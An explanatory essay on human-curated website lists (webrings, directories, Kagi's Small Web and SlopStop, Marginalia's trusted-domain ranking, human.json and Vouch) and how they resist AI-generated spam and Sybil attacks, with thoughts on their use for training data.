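A webring has a keeper who visits each applicant's site and decides whether to admit it. Each member adds a small panel with links to the previous and next members, so a visitor who keeps clicking "next" eventually returns to the start. If one member removes the panel, the loop breaks there until the keeper repairs it. Many rings avoid this by sending every click through a central page, which forwards the visitor to the next working site.

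Links between members of a webring reflect the keeper's judgment about which sites to admit. A gardener in a rose ring links to whichever site comes next on the list, perhaps without having read it. These links can also resemble a link farm. Wu and Davison's link-farm test looks for mutual links with three or more domains, and a member of two rings can have four. The keeper's membership page is a better source for a program to use, because each link there records a decision to admit a member.

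A blogroll is a list of recommended links, usually in the sidebar of its author's blog. Kingsborough LibTech, a library technology blog, describes blogrolls as a popular way to recommend content in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Only the author approves the entries, so the list depends on the author's taste and upkeep. A directory is a larger project in which editors review sites and sort them into categories.

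### Why the large directories closed

Yahoo began as a directory in 1994 and closed the directory at the end of 2014. DMOZ, the volunteer-edited Open Directory that spammers were copying at the time of the AltaVista test, closed in March 2017 with nearly four million sites listed. Directories declined mainly because of scale. According to The Eclectic Light Company, search engines replaced them as the web grew.

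Old entries also need checking, because sites close, move or change hands. If an editor needs two minutes to revisit a site, one pass through four million entries takes about 133,000 hours, or 67 years of full-time work.

Conflicts of interest were harder to fix. The people who know an industry well enough to edit its category often own a site in it, and site owners complained for years that some DMOZ editors listed their own sites and kept competitors out. Google republished DMOZ's listings as its own directory, which made a listing more valuable to marketers and increased the temptation for editors to favor their own sites. Yahoo charged commercial sites $299 a year, which gave it a reason to accept them.

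### Kagi's list of personal blogs

Kagi, a paid search engine, maintains the largest of the lists discussed here. When Kagi launched Small Web in 2023, the list had nearly 6,000 sites. It had grown to more than 30,000 feeds by March 2026, according to Kagi's *Small Web Expansion and Translate goes viral* (2026). A feed is a file in which a site announces new posts.

Anyone can propose a site to Kagi's list through GitHub, a code-sharing site that records every change. Kagi accepts only personal blogs in English and some independent comics and small YouTube channels. A blog must have a post from the past 12 months and no advertisements, newsletter pop-ups or generated text. People who submit their own site must also submit two sites by others. Kagi assembled the first version partly from existing lists, such as collections of blogs by users of the technology forum Hacker News, so many entries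 were selected by more than one person.

The two-site requirement replaced a ban on submitting one's own site. KagiForMe, a user of Kagi's feedback forum, noted that people had immediately started submitting their own blogs despite the ban. If everyone is honest about what they own, self-submitted sites can make up at most a third of the additions made under the requirement. A spammer with three sites and three accounts can get around the requirement.

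Kagi collects recent posts from the listed blogs and adds them to its ordinary search results when they are relevant to the query. It has not published how much of an advantage a listed site gets. Kagi's Quick Answer summarises the top results, so a post from a listed blog can appear in a generated answer.

There seems to be no published test of whether the list improves results or how much generated text it contains. The best independent check of its upkeep is Boone's *The “small web” is bigger than you might think*. Boone wrote a program to download all of the roughly 32,000 feeds on the list. Only about 25,000 were usable, and the other 22% or so were offline, invalid or without dates. About 9,000 had at least one new post a month. Some of the unusable feeds may belong to good sites, but the problem of stale entries has clearly returned.

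Some generated posts have also got through. Tethera, another user of the feedback forum, reported that the first page Small Web showed was an advertising firm's post praising Google's AI ads, apparently written by a language model. Kagi removed the blog. One person on Hacker News said their first five pages included an apparently generated advertisement for a cattle-fencing service and a reprinted Disney press release. These reports don't show how common the problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to comment and these users judged the writing by eye. Running a detector on a few hundred random posts from the list would give a much better estimate.

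The rules also exclude good sites. Commenters on Hacker News gave the example of Sheldon Brown's bicycle repair pages, which are not a blog and have no recent posts, but remain useful although Brown died in 2008. Requiring recent posts keeps dead sites off the list, but it favours frequent writers over people who wrote something definitive once.

### Reporting generated sites

Kagi's SlopStop does the opposite by collecting reports of sites to rank lower. Users flag search results they suspect are AI-generated, and Kagi checks each report. According to Kagi's *SlopStop*, the company lowers a domain's ranking if most of its pages, typically more than 80%, are AI-generated. If a generated page is on a mixed site, Kagi labels the page but doesn't change its ranking. Reviews usually take less than a week, and any user can ask for another review by reporting that a site is not slop.

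The 80% threshold protects an honest site that has a few generated pages, but spammers can also use it to work out how much other material they need. Someone with 1,000 generated pages could bring the generated share down to 80% by adding 250 pages copied from human writers. Kagi judges subdomains separately, which stops one bad section from harming a whole site but also lets a spammer start again on another subdomain.

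Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) announces a plan to build a dataset of generated domains from community reports and use it to develop a detector. This is the clearest known plan to use such judgments for training, although it would train a detector, not a chatbot. Kagi has not published figures on how often its decisions are right.

### Marginalia's trusted sites

Marginalia, a search engine for small and non-commercial sites, uses a list of trusted sites to judge sites not on the list. Viktor Lofgren, a Swedish software engineer, develops it. Its index peaked at about 300 million documents in 2024, according to an older Marginalia page.

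Marginalia's *Trust in Ranking* (2026) describes scoring sites by their links with trusted domains. Lofgren chose a large seed set of domains written almost entirely by people and containing little spam. TrustRank also starts from a seed set, but Marginalia uses only direct links between a site and the trusted domains. A site with few or no such links loses points, usually more if it has 250 or more documents.

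| Links between the site and trusted domains | Penalty, under 250 documents | Penalty, 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The site is itself trusted | 0 | 0 |
| At least five in both directions | 0 | −0.5 |
| At least five from trusted domains | 0 | −1 |
| At least five to trusted domains | −3 | −4 |
| Fewer than five in both directions | −5 | −7 |
| Fewer than five from trusted domains | −5 | −8 |
| Fewer than five to trusted domains | −5 | −10 |
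| None | −15 | −25 |

Counting only direct links prevents the multiplication that made small leaks harmful under TrustRank. If a trusted blogger links to a spam site by mistake, that site benefits but can't pass the benefit to a thousand others. The size rule also makes large farms more expensive. To keep every site under 250 documents, someone with a million generated pages would have to pay for more than 4,000 domains.

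The table also shows that a small site with no connections can reduce its penalty from 15 points to 3 by linking to five trusted domains, which requires nobody's consent. Lofgren keeps the trusted domains secret, but a spammer could link to a few hundred well-liked blogs and probably include five of them. Lofgren expects attackers to need links in both directions for significant success, but by these numbers they could avoid most of the penalty with outgoing links alone. How much the remaining 3 points matter depends on the rest of the ranking formula. A rule that counted only links from trusted domains would fix this weakness, but it would be harder on honest newcomers, whom Lofgren advises to take part in the web by linking to others.

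The evidence that the method works is Lofgren's own impression. The description gives no measurements, and nobody else seems to have tested it. Lofgren found that the usual test queries returned very little spam after the change, with one exception being "search engine", which still returned too many pages about search marketing. Results were similar when the trusted sites came from a Hacker News thread instead. The method works poorly across languages, so Marginalia applies it only to queries in English.

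### Searching only a webring

Lieu is a search engine for one community, released in 2021 by a developer who goes by cblgh. According to its instructions, the software reads the list of links on a webring's page, visits those sites and builds an index from them. The index therefore excludes sites that the ring has not admitted, rather than ranking them lower.

These indexes are tiny. Lieu's February 2024 index of the Merveilles webring covers 174 domains and about 37,000 pages. The installation for the Fediring, another webring, covers 137 domains but only 796 pages. BMann Consulting's *Vancouver Community Search Engine Initial Launch* (2024) describes a third installation, for a local directory that people join by proposing a change on GitHub. Users can also search pages that the listed sites link to, which adds useful material but gives up some control because nobody reviewed those pages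 for admission.

Lieu has no published evaluation either. Keeping spam out depends almost entirely on the ring's keeper, who can realistically read all 174 sites. A ring this size contains no answer to most questions, so Lieu is more useful for finding what a particular group has written about roses than for finding the best page on pruning them.

### Vouching for sites and people

People usually list a site because they think it is worth reading. In a vouching system, people attest that someone else is human or trustworthy. Two new vouching systems appeared in early 2026 in response to AI-generated content.

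The first, human.json, is a small file that site owners add to their sites. Barretto (2026), in *Adding 'human.json' support to this blog*, explains that owners use the file to state that their site has no wholly AI-generated content and to list other sites they vouch for. Readers install a browser extension and choose one or more sites to trust. The extension then rates other sites by how many vouches, or hops, separate them from the trusted sites.

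It is hard to give this kind of vouch honestly. In *Human.json*, Batchelder (2026) searched browser history for personal sites to vouch for, then pointed out that nobody can be sure another person's site contains no AI text, but joined anyway. If others apply the same standard, a vouch means that a site seems human-written to someone who likes it. That is still useful, but much weaker than the claim in the file.

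Earlier attempts at a web of trust also attracted few users. Reasons suggested on shkspr.mobi include that PGP, an encryption program whose users sign one another's keys, is difficult to use, and that people are reluctant to publish whom they know. A human.json file is far simpler to make, but it still publishes some of these connections.

The second system, Vouch, controls who may contribute to open-source software. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, argues that projects could trust people by default because writing a plausible change to a program required some understanding of it, and that AI has removed this barrier. Willison (2026) writes in *Vouch* that projects now face a deluge of worthless generated submissions. With Vouch, a project can refuse contributions from anyone its trusted members have not vouched for, and can block people they have denounced. Each project sets its own standard.

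A maintainer can base a vouch on code the person has submitted or on earlier discussions, which are better evidence than a site's writing style. The vouch also concerns conduct, so a contributor who uses AI carefully can still qualify. GitHub users had bookmarked Vouch 3,024 times by 16 February, 11 days after Hashimoto created it (Ecosyste.ms, 2026). Bookmarks show interest rather than use, and there seem to be no published figures on how many bad submissions Vouch has prevented.

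Projects can also combine their lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains. A good contributor then doesn't have to earn trust again at every project. But if 50 projects accept one another's lists, one careless vouch admits someone to all of them.

### How many fakes can get in

Creating many fake identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Because anyone can create a million accounts that vouch for one another, a safe system has to depend on how many vouches connect honest members to fake ones, not on the total number of vouches.

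Suppose trust starts with an honest member and flows along vouches like water through pipes. Each vouch can carry at most *c* units, and admitting a new member uses up one unit. Every route from the honest starting point to a fake must at some point cross a vouch that an honest member gave to a fake. If there are *g* such vouches, the number of admitted fakes *F* has a limit:

*F* ≤ *c* · *g*

If members make 10 mistaken vouches and each vouch has a capacity of 5, at most 50 fakes get in, whether the attacker created 100 or a million. SybilLimit, a 2008 protocol that uses random walks through a social network, has a comparable guarantee. The number of fakes it accepts per mistaken vouch grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest members.

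Limiting the number of hops does not provide this guarantee. Suppose a reader of human.json files accepts sites up to three hops away, and a site one hop away mistakenly vouches for a fake. The fake, two hops away, can then vouch for a million others, and the reader will accept them all because they are three hops away. Limiting how much trust each vouch can pass on would prevent this. Vouch can meet the bound with *c* = 1 if a project doesn't let newly admitted people vouch for others, since each mistake then admits only one account.

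The bound is useful only under several assumptions:

- The starting point is honest.
- Honest members rarely vouch for fakes. If 1,000 members give 10 vouches each and 5% are mistaken, then *g* is 500, and with *c* = 5 the limit rises to 2,500 fakes, more than the number of honest members.
- Honest members are well connected. If only three vouches link 200 rose growers to everyone else, at most 15 of them get in when *c* = 5.
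- Identities do not change hands. In human.json, whoever owns a web address owns its identity, so the buyer of an expired domain also inherits its vouches.

These systems are unfair to outsiders because they require good connections. The algorithm cannot distinguish a remote community of real people, perhaps writing in another language, from a cluster of fakes, because few vouches lead to either. Raising *c* admits more of both. The bound also does not guarantee quality, since a real person can vouch for another real person who publishes generated articles.

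### How much of the web the lists cover

Kagi's 32,000 entries equal about 0.014% of the 235.0 million hosts in Common Crawl's link graph for summer 2026. This percentage understates the list's coverage, because most hosts are not personal blogs and many have little to read.

Active feeds are a fairer comparison. Nottingham (2026), in *Web Feeds in 2026*, examined 196,598 of the web's more popular sites and found 141,380 feeds that had entries and signs of an update within the past year. The 25,000 usable feeds that Boone counted equal 18% of that number. But most of Kagi's sites are probably too small to be in Nottingham's sample, and many other small sites also have feeds, so Kagi's true share of active feeds must be below 18%, probably far below. A more exact estimate is impossible because no reliable count of active personal blogs exists.

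The list also produces too little text to train a large language model on its own. Boone counted 1,251 updates on 15 March 2026, or about 457,000 a year at that rate. If each update averaged 1,000 tokens, a year's updates would total under half a billion tokens, compared with 19 billion in the Reddit-linked pages used for GPT-3. That would be enough to provide examples for a quality classifier or seeds for a method like TrustRank. Small sites may be worth using this way, since Badoni and colleagues found text from peripheral hosts useful.

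No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it trains language models on Kagi's list, Marginalia's trusted domains or the members of a webring. Kagi's list is public, so a developer could use it without saying so. Common Crawl has probably collected many of the listed sites, but its archive does not mark them as chosen by a person.

### What happens if large systems use them

Small networks resist manipulation partly because spammers have little to gain from it. Kagi has more than 75,000 members, while a place in Google's results can reach billions of people. A webring offers an even smaller audience, and its keeper and members may know one another well enough to notice a stranger with an odd site. Members who recommend spam also lose standing with people whose opinion they value, which deters them more than a ban deters someone with thousands of accounts.

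These advantages shrink as a network grows. One commenter on Hacker News predicted that spammers would target the small web with generated content if the small web became popular enough. The spam that overwhelmed the relaunched Digg supports this prediction. If a major AI developer announced that it favoured sites on Kagi's list, marketers would have a strong reason to start "personal" blogs, and the volunteers who review submissions would face the same pressures as DMOZ's editors did.

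A larger list could still be worth the risk if it also became broader. Commenters complained that technology dominates Kagi's list, and one who clicked through more than a hundred posts said that over 90% were about language models and coding agents. The list began with Hacker News users' blogs, which likely explains the skew. A model that learned to recognise good writing from this list would probably favour programmers' blogs over equally good writing about farming or local history. Recruiting list keepers from other communities would help more than asking the same people to submit more sites.

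An older version of a list is much harder to game than the current one. In 2023, Kagi accepted a blog onto its list only if it had a post at least three years old, so the blog had to predate ChatGPT. The later rules do not include this requirement, and by 2026 a three-year-old post could be AI-generated. But GitHub keeps the list's history, so a developer could start from the 2023 version, drop domains that have since changed owners, and review newer entries more strictly. People who started writing after 2023 would then have to wait longer for anyone to find them.
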